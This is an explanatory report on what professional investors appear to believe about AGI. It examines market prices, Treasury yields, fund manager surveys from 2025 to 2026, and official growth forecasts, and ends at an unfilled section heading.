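# What Professional Investors Believe About AGI, and How They Invest

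## What would it mean for an investor to expect AGI, and how could anyone tell?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all paid cognitive work at least as well as people. Professional investors are the people and institutions that manage money for a living, most of it other people's. They own shares in the companies that build AI, lend to those companies, and buy stakes in private laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had combined capital expenditure of $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026.

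*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls spending on that scale an implicit forecast about AGI, but also gives reasons for doubt. A company may spend because it fears falling behind a rival, or because it has few other attractive uses for its cash. What investors do with these companies' shares is even less reliable evidence of their views on AGI. Many hold AI shares simply because those shares make up much of the index their clients compare their results with, and some were selling in the autumn of 2026 for reasons that had little to do with AGI.

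### AGI, transformative AI and explosive growth

Companies have defined AGI to suit themselves. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition used here is similar but sets a higher bar, with "nearly all" in place of "most". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes two much looser definitions. In a 2023 contract, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, as The Information first reported. The other definition came from a March 2026 podcast, whose host asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether AI could start a company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that it already could, and that AGI was therefore here.

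Academic definitions of AGI tend not to involve money. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains and warns that the resulting score does not directly predict automation.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings on a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI need not be general, so a system that only read papers and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Karnofsky worked, later complained that most people misunderstand the definition, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution". A fund manager who writes about "transformative AI" in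 a letter may therefore not mean it in Karnofsky's sense.

*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year for world output, compared with about 3% a year since 1900. Other writers put it at 20%. At 30%, the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Electrification took about 70 years in Britain and the United States, and would have taken seven at ten times the pace.

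AGI could arrive without explosive growth following soon, or at all. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects the economy; in American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. They also report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same odds to full automation of labour until 2116. Economists also disagree widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate of under 2% extra US output over a decade with arguments for growth of more than 30% a year. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the models behind such figures and finds that growth after AGI depends radically on their assumptions.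 Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that AGI could be built and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", a remark quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

Expecting large AI profits is a weaker belief than any of these. If the AI industry earned $500 billion a year, its profits would equal about 1.6% of US output, which Wachter and Wachter put at roughly $31.5 trillion for 2026. Economic growth could still be ordinary. The $100 billion in the Microsoft contract is about 0.3% of US output, so a company could pass that test with a popular office assistant. AGI also doesn't guarantee profits to the firms that build it. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them like Uber and Lyft, which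 earn money but far less than Google or Apple.

### Who the investors are

Professional investors differ in whose money they invest and how soon their results are judged. Pension funds, insurers, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds, known together as asset owners, invest to meet obligations that last decades, but their boards review returns every quarter and may dismiss a manager after two or three bad years. Asset owners give much of their money to fund managers, who invest it for a fee, along with household savings. Clients usually judge these fund managers over one to five years.

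Hedge funds take money from institutions and rich individuals. They can borrow and bet on falling prices, but they typically report every month, and their clients can often withdraw their money at a few months' notice. Venture investors buy stakes in young private companies with money that institutions commit for about ten years, and they need a few big successes to cover the losses from many failures. Lenders (banks, bond funds and private credit funds) use money from depositors, savers and insurers, and their horizon is the life of the loan. Analysts at investment banks publish earnings forecasts and share-price targets for the bank's clients, usually for the next twelve months, but don't manage money themselves.

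These arrangements limit what each group's behaviour can reveal about its beliefs. An analyst who sets a twelve-month target doesn't need an opinion about 2031. A lender collects only interest and principal, however rich AGI makes the borrower, so lending on easy terms requires only the belief that the borrower will stay solvent. A venture fund can lose no more than its stake in a laboratory, but its potential gain is unlimited, so a partner who thinks AGI is unlikely may still invest.

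### Belief, statement, position and price

A belief is what an investor privately thinks will happen. A statement is what the investor publishes, a position is what they own or owe, and a market price is the combined result of many positions. People often present evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

Statements, beliefs and positions can differ, as an example from September 2026 shows. On Sunday the 6th, Huang wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. The AI critic Gary Marcus immediately asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang's belief is less clear because, as Kahn notes, he had put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent" in the March podcast. Roytburg reports that an Nvidia board member, Mark Stevens, had filed the week before to sell up to $1 billion of shares. Directors may sell to spread risk or to pay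 for something, and his reason is not clear from the filing.

On Tuesday, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%, while Nvidia fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, said traders were selling Nvidia to buy companies like CoreWeave that depend more on OpenAI. The price moves could also mean that investors did not believe Huang, or that they had expected AGI all along and Nvidia's share price already reflected it.

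Investors with more money also have more influence on prices. In a 2023 analysis of AI and interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe asset prices as, crudely, a wealth-weighted average across investors. A small fund therefore has little effect on prices, even if its partners are certain of AGI.

### Why a price is not a probability

Buyers of a share pay today for money they may receive later. To value the share, they multiply each possible payoff by its probability, add the results, and reduce the total to account for the wait and the risk. The discount rate is the yearly rate of that reduction.

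Take a share that will be worth $100 in five years if AI disappoints. One investor sees a 60% chance that AI products sell well and lift it to $150. Another thinks AI will very probably disappoint, but gives a 2% chance to an AGI that would make the share worth $1,600. Their sums are:

- modest success: 0.60 × $150 + 0.40 × $100 = $130
- AGI: 0.02 × $1,600 + 0.98 × $100 = $130

At a discount rate of 8% a year, both will pay about $88 today. An outsider who sees only the $88 cannot tell which of them set the price. A third investor, who gives AGI a 10% chance but expects it to lift the share only to $400, would also pay about $88. Estimating the implied probability of AGI from a share price therefore requires assuming the payoff first, and any error in that assumption carries over into the estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds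 that there is no otherwise identical company, without any prospect of AGI, to compare Nvidia with.

The discount rate can also change. If it rose from 8% to 12%, the same expected $130 would be worth $74 today. Halperin argues that AGI could push Nvidia's shares down through this effect, because faster growth should raise interest rates across the economy.

Money also matters more to people in some futures than in others. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote from an outline by a Federal Reserve Board economist, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their livelihoods. In its baseline case, a sudden leap in AI cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. At the assumed aversion to risk, a dollar after the leap is worth about as much to the household as 3.2 dollars without the leap. With that weight, a 0.6% chance of AGI supports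 the $88 price in the example above, rather than 2%. A 1% chance per period of such a leap roughly doubles the price-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to other shares. The size of the effect depends on the chosen inputs, but its direction suggests that some buyers may pay a high price for AI shares out of fear, even if they think such a leap is very unlikely.

Because shares are so ambiguous, several economists look at government bonds, whose payments do not depend on AI profits. Chow and colleagues start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

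r = ρ + σg

Here g is expected growth, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they will not live to see it), and σ is how strongly they prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and so do people who fear extinction, because they may not live to spend their savings. When people save less, lenders become scarce and real rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a move from 2% growth to a certain 30% takes the real rate from 3% to 31%. Actual real rates have risen far less, by three or four percentage points since 2021 according to Roytburg, and Halperin attributes part of that rise to the data-centre boom.

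The equation assumes certainty, but uncertainty lowers interest rates because worried people save more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the bond manager PIMCO, argues that AI may hold rates down over the medium term even as it raises growth later.

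The best direct evidence has been interpreted in opposite ways. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, first circulated in 2025 and revised in July 2026) tracked US Treasury yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls clustered around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi infer that investors take transformative AI seriously, while Halperin thinks the same pattern would suggest that the releases disappointed them. Low real rates are thus strong evidence against a confident, widely shared expectation of explosive growth, but weak evidence against a belief in AGI with slow or uncertain effects on growth.

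### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that investors do not expect AGI soon and see AI as one more technology that may or may not be profitable. A second is that they expect AI to be very profitable without reaching AGI. A third is that they expect AGI but cannot or will not trade on it. The first two both involve doubt about AGI and differ only in what investors expect AI to earn, but each of the three should produce different evidence.

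| Evidence | No AGI soon | Profitable AI, no AGI | AGI expected, but no trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Low odds or late dates for AGI; doubts that AI spending will pay | Optimism about earnings and productivity; low odds for AGI | Anonymous answers put AGI within years, well ahead of what the same firms publish |
| Growth forecasts | Close to the usual rate | The usual rate plus a fraction of a point, or a little more | Conventional in public, with much faster growth in internal scenarios |
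| Loans | High interest and early repayment for AI borrowers | Easy terms where customers have signed long contracts | Lenders with a free hand avoid long fixed-rate loans and firms that AGI would displace |
| Holdings | AI shares at or below their weight in the index | Extra chip and cloud shares, beside ordinary long-term bonds | Ordinary portfolios at constrained funds; concentrated AI bets in personal accounts and unconstrained funds |

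An investor who expects AGI may have good reasons not to trade on that belief. Chow and colleagues point out that a bet on rising interest rates can lose money for so long that the investor has to close it before rates rise. If AI caused a sudden catastrophe, the market might never correct, and the bet would never pay off. Fund managers also have to worry that clients may leave long before 2030.

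The hypothesis that investors believe in AGI but don't trade on that belief is hard to disprove, because a portfolio with no AGI bet is equally consistent with disbelief. The hypothesis needs positive evidence, which could come from comparing investors under different constraints. A venture partner with capital committed for ten years, or a hedge fund manager investing a personal fortune, can act on a belief that a pension fund manager must keep out of the portfolio. If constraints are what hold believers back, the least constrained investors should be betting on AGI much more heavily than the rest.

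## What do fund managers say about AI when they are surveyed?

Bank of America's monthly Global Fund Manager Survey is one of the most closely watched polls of professional investors. From mid-2025 to November 2026, the managers who answered were mostly optimistic about shares, often worried about an AI bubble, and increasingly convinced that companies were investing too much. The standard questions do not mention AGI, so the answers provide very little evidence about whether the managers expect it.

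### How the Bank of America survey works

The respondents manage institutional money, mutual funds and hedge funds around the world, according to Trusted Insight's *Investors are ignoring their own warnings*. They answer over about a week, and the bank publishes the results around mid-month, so the 17 November 2026 issue was still the latest in early December.

The panel is much smaller than in October 2021, when the bank's strategists reported a record 430 panellists (Hartnett, Jones and colleagues, 2021). Reports for November 2026 give either 193 panellists with $526 billion under management or 169 with $461 billion. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) attributes the larger count to the overall survey. The smaller count probably covers those who answered the global questions, since the bank also polls managers about particular regions.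 Together, the 169 managed less money than the $755 billion that forecasters expected five American technology companies to invest in 2026.

Those 169 respondents are not a random sample of the profession. Even if they were, a result of 34% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so small monthly changes mean little.

Some published percentages are differences between two groups of managers. A manager is overweight in technology when it makes up a larger share of the fund than of the benchmark, the index against which clients judge the fund. The "net overweight" is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. If 40% are overweight, 28% are underweight and the rest match the index, the net figure is 12%. Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) warns against mistaking this for the share of assets that managers hold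 in technology. The net figure also ignores the size of each position, so a manager who cuts a large overweight to a small one still counts as overweight.

Managers answer two other questions by naming a single danger. The "biggest tail risk" is the unlikely event that they think would do the most damage to markets. The "most crowded trade" is the position that they think the most investors already hold, so that a rush to sell would push the price down sharply. According to mrzepczynski (2019), a finance blogger, investors in a crowded trade share an expectation that may reverse, whereas with a tail risk they often don't know how the market would respond. The tail-risk results show only how worries rank against each other, so fewer managers may name an AI bubble simply because something else has begun to look worse.

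The bank uses the answers to time trades, usually against the majority. One of its rules is to sell shares when managers' average cash holding is 4% of assets or less, presumably because they then have little money left to buy with. *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that, by the bank's count, cash had been as low as it was in November 2025 on 20 occasions since 2002, and shares fell within one to three months each time.

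### From split opinion to record worry

In August 2025, 41% of the fund managers surveyed thought AI shares were in a bubble and 52% did not (interactive investor, *Fund managers stay bullish despite tariff and AI fears*). The survey covered 197 managers with $475 billion (Lloyds Bank, *Fund managers get bullish as trade threat recedes*). A month later, a record number thought shares in general were overvalued, yet the net overweight in shares doubled to 28%. That survey covered 165 managers with $426 billion (Lloyds Bank, *Fund managers pile into tech stocks despite record overvaluation fears*, 2025).

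By October 2025, fund managers named an AI bubble more often than any other tail risk, ahead of inflation and geopolitics, Quartz reported. That month 33% of managers chose it, and in November 45% did. In November, for the first time since August 2005, more managers said companies were investing too much than said they were investing too little. The gap was 20 points, and the bank linked the change to the size and financing of AI spending.

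The same managers thought well of the technology itself. In November 2025, 53% told the bank that AI was already raising productivity, and 43% chose widespread productivity gains from AI as the development that would help markets most in 2026. The proportion who said AI shares were in a bubble was also 53%.

Over the winter, fund managers became more confident about shares but no less worried about AI. In December, investingLive described them as the most bullish in three and a half years, though they still considered an AI bubble the biggest tail risk. In February 2026, a record number said companies were overinvesting. *Why fund managers are ‘uber-bullish’ despite AI concerns* (Baxter, 2026) reports that sentiment that month was also the most optimistic since June 2021.

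In April only 5% of managers named an AI bubble as their biggest worry, because 44% were more worried about geopolitical conflict. In May, managers raised their allocation to shares by more than in any other month BofA Global Research (2026) has recorded, and their technology overweight was the largest since February 2024.

The June 2026 issue had the most detailed questions about AI shares. Bu, in *高处不胜寒？*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the stages from which managers chose:

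- 56% placed AI shares in a "boom", in which gains build and fear of missing out draws in more buyers.
- 21% chose "euphoria", the stage of extreme valuations.
- 9% chose "profit-taking", when large investors begin to sell.

A record 80% of managers called owning semiconductor shares the most crowded trade. Only 9% thought share prices already fully reflected AI's benefits. Managers had nevertheless cut their net overweight in technology from 33% to 26% and in shares generally from 50% to 38%.

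Fund managers soon bought back into shares. In August a net 56% were overweight in shares, the highest since 2021, according to Sanders's *Equity overweight surges to highest level since 2021 in BofA survey* (2026). Xu's *美银全球基金经理调查：债市失控已升至第二大尾部风险，仅次于AI泡沫* adds that 71% expected no hyperscaler (a company with one of the largest data-centre networks) to announce a cut in 2026 to its capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips. Bond yields then displaced AI as the biggest worry, and a third of managers named them in September, according to Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026).

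Fund managers' net overweight in technology reached 37% in October, the highest since August 2020, according to JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). Of the managers surveyed, 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not.

### The November 2026 reversal

The bank polled managers from 6 to 12 November, while semiconductor shares were falling. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that managers' net overweight in technology dropped from 37% to 12%, the steepest monthly fall since June 2006. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, as cited by Eastmoney, fell 27% between the start of October and 16 November. John links the market's fall to worries that data-centre spending might slow after the American midterm elections.

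Fifty-two percent of the managers expected a hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, up from 30% in October. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 42% wanted companies to use their cash to strengthen their balance sheets, 33% wanted payouts to shareholders, and 16% wanted more investment. Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's chief investment strategist, summed up the mood as "Euphoria on boom & AI over."

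In the November survey, 34% of managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk. Another 31% named a credit event at a hyperscaler, meaning that such a company might struggle to pay its debts. A figure of 65% for managers who saw AI as the greatest danger can include both answers, so it is consistent with a figure of 34% for those who feared an AI bubble.

A net 38% of managers said companies were overinvesting, a new record. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) also reports that 38% named hyperscaler bonds as the most likely source of a credit event, which had overtaken private credit, at 30%.

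Other evidence on what investors did that month is mixed. The hedge fund Third Point told clients it had cut its holdings in semiconductors, data-centre shares and hyperscalers, which fits the survey. Funds that specialise in technology shares took in a net $2.6 billion in the week to 11 November, according to LSEG Lipper data quoted by Eastmoney, but those flows include money from households and institutions that don't take part in Bank of America's survey.

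### Why managers fear a bubble and stay invested

Managers did not hold more cash when fear of a bubble was common, as they would have if they had acted directly on that fear. The table combines figures from Lichtenberg, JRJ, Kommersant, Xu, Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets* and Baxter's *Why fund managers are still bullish* (2026). The August count probably covers the wider group that includes regional respondents.

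| Issue | Managers | Assets | AI bubble as biggest tail risk | Average cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 172 | $475bn | 45% | 3.7% |
| June 2026 | 172 | $465bn | 28% | 4.1% |
| August 2026 | 203 | $581bn | 32% | 3.5% |
| October 2026 | 161 | $453bn | 23% | 3.9% |
| November 2026 | 169 | $461bn | 34% | 3.6% |

Part of the puzzle may come from assuming that the managers who expect a bubble are the same ones who are overweight in technology. In October 2026, 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027. A net overweight of 37% in technology requires only 37% of managers to be overweight, if none are underweight, and all of them could have come from the other 55%. The published results do not show how individual managers answered both questions.

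Some managers must have held both views, though. In June, 80% called semiconductors the most crowded trade, while the net overweight in technology was 26%. The two figures add up to 106%, so if the same panel answered both questions, at least 6% of managers were overweight in technology while considering semiconductors the most crowded trade. Bu reports that in the bank's Asian survey that month, 41% of managers were staying overweight in AI without any hedge, while another 41% were reducing their risk by betting against popular AI shares, holding fewer of them or moving to other shares.

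A manager can also call a crash the biggest tail risk without expecting one. The manager may think it has a one-in-ten chance, choose it because nothing else would do as much damage, and still expect to make money by holding the shares.

A manager who is sure that AI shares are overpriced may still hold them for fear of losing clients by selling too early. Suppose AI shares make up 30% of an index and rise another 40% before they crash, while everything else stays flat. The index gains 12%, but a fund that sold its AI shares before the rise gains nothing, and its clients may leave before the crash. In June most managers placed AI shares in the boom stage and not yet in euphoria, which suggests that many expected further gains. The survey had no question about pressure from clients, so how much it matters is a guess.

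Managers who say that companies are overinvesting in AI can consistently hold shares in the companies doing the spending. A Microsoft shareholder, for example, may want the company to build fewer data centres because the unspent cash would go to shareholders or repay debt. These managers have less reason to hold suppliers such as Nvidia, which sells the chips, because the same cut would hurt them.

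When managers cut their technology holdings in November, most apparently moved the money elsewhere in the stock market. The net overweight in shares slipped only from 44% to 41%, and just 3% of managers predicted a recession. Hartnett thought managers were still not frightened enough for technology shares to be a bargain, since past buying opportunities had come after they went underweight.

### What the answers can reveal about AGI

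Most of the bank's questions are about current prices and positions, or about the next six to twelve months, so a manager who expects AGI in 2030 has no obvious way to say so. The answers also change too fast to reflect views about AGI. The share who named an AI bubble rose from 5% to 28% between April and June 2026, and expectations of a capex cut rose by 22 points between October and November. Opinions about when machines will match people at paid work are unlikely to change that much in weeks.

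Investors can fear a bubble whether or not they believe in AGI. A bubble means that share prices are higher than future profits will justify. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could still call AI shares a bubble because, as Basil Halperin argued in September 2026, competition could leave the companies that build AGI with modest profits. The same shares could look cheap to someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy but sees that office software is selling well.

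The question about whether AI's benefits are fully priced in has a similar problem, because managers have to decide for themselves what the benefits are. The 91% who did not say "fully priced in" could include some who expect slightly better profit margins and others who expect the end of office work.

Questions about economic growth are no more revealing. In August 2026, 43% of managers expected a "boom" in the world economy, which the bank defines as growth and inflation both above trend. (June's "boom" question was about AI shares.) With trend growth near 3%, a manager who forecast 3.5% growth and one who forecast 30% would give the same answer. No published result shows how many managers, if any, expected 30%.

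In August the bank asked managers about AI and jobs, which was the closest it came to asking about AI timelines. Xu reports that 58% of managers expected no broad disruption of the labour market by AI before 2028, and that 31% expected no substantial disruption at all. It is unclear whether the 31% are part of the 58%. If they are, up to 42% of managers may have expected disruption before 2028; if not, at most 11% did.

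The 31% are the clearest sceptics in these results. AI that could do nearly all paid cognitive work would almost certainly disrupt employment at some point, so these managers probably either do not expect AGI or were thinking only of the next few years. The "2028 or later" answers are harder to interpret, because those managers could expect either AGI in 2027 with a slow rollout or a gradual spread of better software without AGI.

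### Robocap's survey of 100 investors

Robocap, a London fund manager, came closer to asking about AI's future capabilities. It commissioned the research company Pureprofile to survey 100 senior investors online in May 2026, as *Pro Investors Think AI-Induced Growth Booster Is Close* (Cheesley, 2026) reports. The investors worked at pension funds, insurers' asset managers, family offices (which manage rich families' money) and wealth managers in eight countries or territories, and together managed $513 billion.

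Financial Investigator's *Robocap* reports that 96% of those surveyed believed a tenfold increase in the computing power behind current AI models would deliver a breakthrough in what AI can achieve. Cheesley adds that they expected it within the year. Investors rarely agree this closely, and the result deserves suspicion. The statement, as reported, assumes the tenfold increase and doesn't define "breakthrough", so a much better coding assistant would count. The firm Robocap also runs a fund that invests in robotics and AI shares, and it gains customers if other investors think a breakthrough is near.

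The same people's growth forecasts are more informative because they quantify the breakthrough's potential effect. On average, they expected productivity gains from AI to account for 22% of world growth in 2026 and 30% in three years. About one in five thought the later figure could be 40% or more.

These are shares of growth, and they sound larger than they are. If the world economy grows by 3% in 2026, AI's 22% share is about 0.7 percentage points and everything else contributes 2.3. Suppose that the rest of the economy keeps contributing the same amount. Total growth then works out as follows:

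- AI share of 30%: 2.34 ÷ 0.70 = 3.3% a year
- AI share of 40%: 2.34 ÷ 0.60 = 3.9% a year

For the economy to grow by 30% a year, AI's share would have to be about 92%. The average respondent thus expected an imminent breakthrough but only slightly faster economic growth than usual. Investors who believe AI will be profitable without AGI could be expected to answer this way, but so could those who believe AGI will take many years to affect output.

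The investors expected AI to disrupt office work first: 31% chose marketing and sales, and 29% chose services such as law, finance and accounting. Real estate was the most common choice for last, at 28%. These answers rank industries without giving dates, so they don't show whether the investors thought AI would take over most of the work in any of them.

### The questions that would settle it

Neither Bank of America's published results nor Robocap's contain a probability of AGI, a date for it, or the odds of growth far above the usual rate. Three questions could supply them:

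1. What is the probability that, by the end of 2030, AI will be able to do nearly all paid cognitive work at least as well as people?
2. What is the probability that world output, after inflation, will grow by an average of more than 5% a year from 2031 to 2035? And by more than 20%?
3. If you were certain that the answer to the first question was zero, what would you change in the fund you manage, and what would you change in your own savings?

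The first question asks for a probability because a yes-or-no answer would group a manager who sees a 5% chance of AGI with one who sees 45%, and the two should hold very different portfolios. The second asks about a five-year average because output can jump for a year when an economy recovers from a recession. It needs two thresholds because 6% growth would be extraordinary for the world economy but still far from explosive.

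Wording would matter a great deal. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast dates for two similar-sounding milestones were almost 70 years apart. A careful pollster would ask half the managers the first question as written, and ask the other half when AI will actually be doing most of that work.

The third question would test whether managers expect AGI but cannot trade on it. If they gave AGI high odds and had bet their own savings on it but not their clients' money, the constraints of the job would be the likely explanation. If they gave it high odds but had bet neither, they might not believe their own answer, or they might see no good way to profit from AGI. Low odds from hedge fund managers and venture investors, who are freer than most to act on unusual views, would be stronger evidence that the profession doesn't expect AGI soon.

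## Do official and bank forecasts include explosive growth?

The main official and bank forecasts do not include explosive growth. The White House has the highest forecast for American economic growth, at 3.0% a year, and most others are close to 2%. Many of these forecasters expect AI to raise growth, but by between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year.

Economists have also answered the kind of question that fund manager surveys leave out. Their answers show that a person can expect something very like AGI and still forecast fairly ordinary growth.

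### What the forecasters expect

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). AI contributes to that forecast mainly through construction. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder 2026) attributes the IMF's latest small upgrade largely to investment in AI infrastructure, which helps hardware suppliers such as South Korea and Malaysia most. Building a data centre adds to output even if its AI never automates any work. The IMF also assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, whereas someone expecting AGI would assume roughly the opposite.

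The IMF treats productivity gains from AI as a possible addition to its growth forecast. In its January 2026 update, it estimated that they could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, depending on how quickly countries adopt AI. The top of that range would lift world growth to a little over 4%. IMF staff have also run a scenario-planning exercise on AI, described separately from the main forecast in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, 2026).

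The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, expects economic growth to average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). Lawder and Cowan report that AI contributes about 0.1 percentage points a year to this. That is consistent with *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the* (Bove, 2026), which gives output as 1% higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI. CBO (2026) also expects an ageing population to hold back the labour supply over the same years, so AI mostly makes up for missing workers.

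The CBO also estimates a two-thirds chance that growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036, including inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year. Explosive growth would be far above that range, so the CBO's estimate allows at most a small chance of it.

The forecast for government debt also assumes ordinary growth. The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of output in 2026 to 120% in 2036. In October 2026 the agency's head said the economy would have to grow by 5 to 6% for growth alone to stabilize the debt, and called that "probably not plausible" (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). At 20% a year, output would double in under four years, and the debt would soon be small relative to output.

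The 3.0% forecast comes from the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) and covers the eleven-year federal budget window. The administration has argued that AI's productivity gains support lower interest rates because companies can produce more without raising prices. Lawder and Cowan note that Kevin Warsh adopted this argument when he was the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve. The argument makes sense for a modest productivity gain, but if people expected explosive growth, real interest rates should rise steeply, for the reasons Chow and colleagues gave.

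In December 2025, the Federal Reserve projected US growth of 2.3% in 2026 and 2.0% in 2027, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared nine forecasts of average US growth for 2025 to 2029. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, including those from Goldman Sachs, Deloitte and the OECD. The ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

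A large estimate of AI's potential can be compatible with an ordinary forecast. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. That decade would start only after companies had widely adopted the technology, so little of the gain had to appear in a forecast that ended in 2029.

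In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published an article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr that charted several possible paths for US output per person, including explosive growth. In that scenario, a benign "singularity", machines keep improving until scarcity ends and output per person shoots up. In another, machines wipe out humanity and output falls to zero. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for putting much weight on either, and thought it more reasonable to expect an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth for ten years.

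| Forecaster | Period | AI's addition to yearly growth | Most extreme figure or path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 2026–2036 | About 0.1 points | Total growth of 5.1% a year, inflation included, at the top of its two-thirds range |
| IMF, January 2026 | Medium term | 0.1 to 0.8 points, as an upside case | 0.8 points |
| OECD, 2025 | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity, in the countries most exposed to AI | 1.3 points |
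| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Ten years after wide adoption | About 1.5 points of labour productivity | Not compared here |
| Dallas Fed, June 2025 | Ten years | 0.3 points of productivity | Singularity, or extinction |

### How economists build the figures

Many estimates of AI's effect on growth start from a list of the tasks that people do at work. Daron Acemoglu used this approach in 2024 to arrive at a gain of only about 0.07 points a year. The sum has four steps, shown here with round numbers that give a result close to his:

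1. Estimate how much of the economy's work AI could do or speed up: 20%.
2. Estimate how much of that work will be worth handing to AI within ten years, after the cost of installing and checking it: 25%. That leaves 5% of all work.
3. Estimate how much AI will cut the cost of those tasks: 15%. Across the economy the saving is 5% × 15% = 0.75%.
4. Spread the gain over the ten years: about 0.075 points a year.

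Economists who use the same method can disagree widely because the method multiplies its first three numbers. With 60%, 50% and 30%, the saving is 9% over ten years, or roughly 0.9 percentage points a year. Karger and colleagues summarise Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's 2024 estimate as 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how fast companies adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. The World Bank (2026) cites Aghion and Bunel for an illustrative scenario in which AI significantly changes the path of world growth.

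No believable inputs to this method produce explosive growth. If AI could do every task in the economy, all of them were worth automating, and AI halved the cost of each, the same resources would produce twice as much. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 7% a year. For AI to deliver 30% a year for a decade, output would have to rise nearly fourteenfold and the cost of everything, from surgery to roofing, would have to fall by 93%. Even then, growth would return to normal in the eleventh year, because the method includes only one round of savings.

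Models of explosive growth add a feedback loop in which AI's output is used to make more and better machines. For example, suppose machines could do all work, including building more machines. If each machine produced goods worth its own cost every year, owners reinvested 40% of output, and 10% of machines wore out annually, the economy would grow by 30% a year for as long as materials and energy lasted. This can't happen today because there would soon be too few people to operate the extra machines.

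Full automation alone would not produce explosive growth. A modern economy has roughly $3 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of yearly output. If that ratio held, the same reinvestment would produce only about 3% growth. The machines would also have to become much cheaper or more productive, which is why so much of the argument concerns AI that does research. Aghion and Bunel think the gains from AI will probably be temporary unless it also automates the production of ideas.

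In a 2023 review, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek described models in which automating both production and research makes the growth rate keep rising. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who take such models seriously, gave explosive growth about even odds by 2100, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

### What economists forecast when told to assume rapid progress

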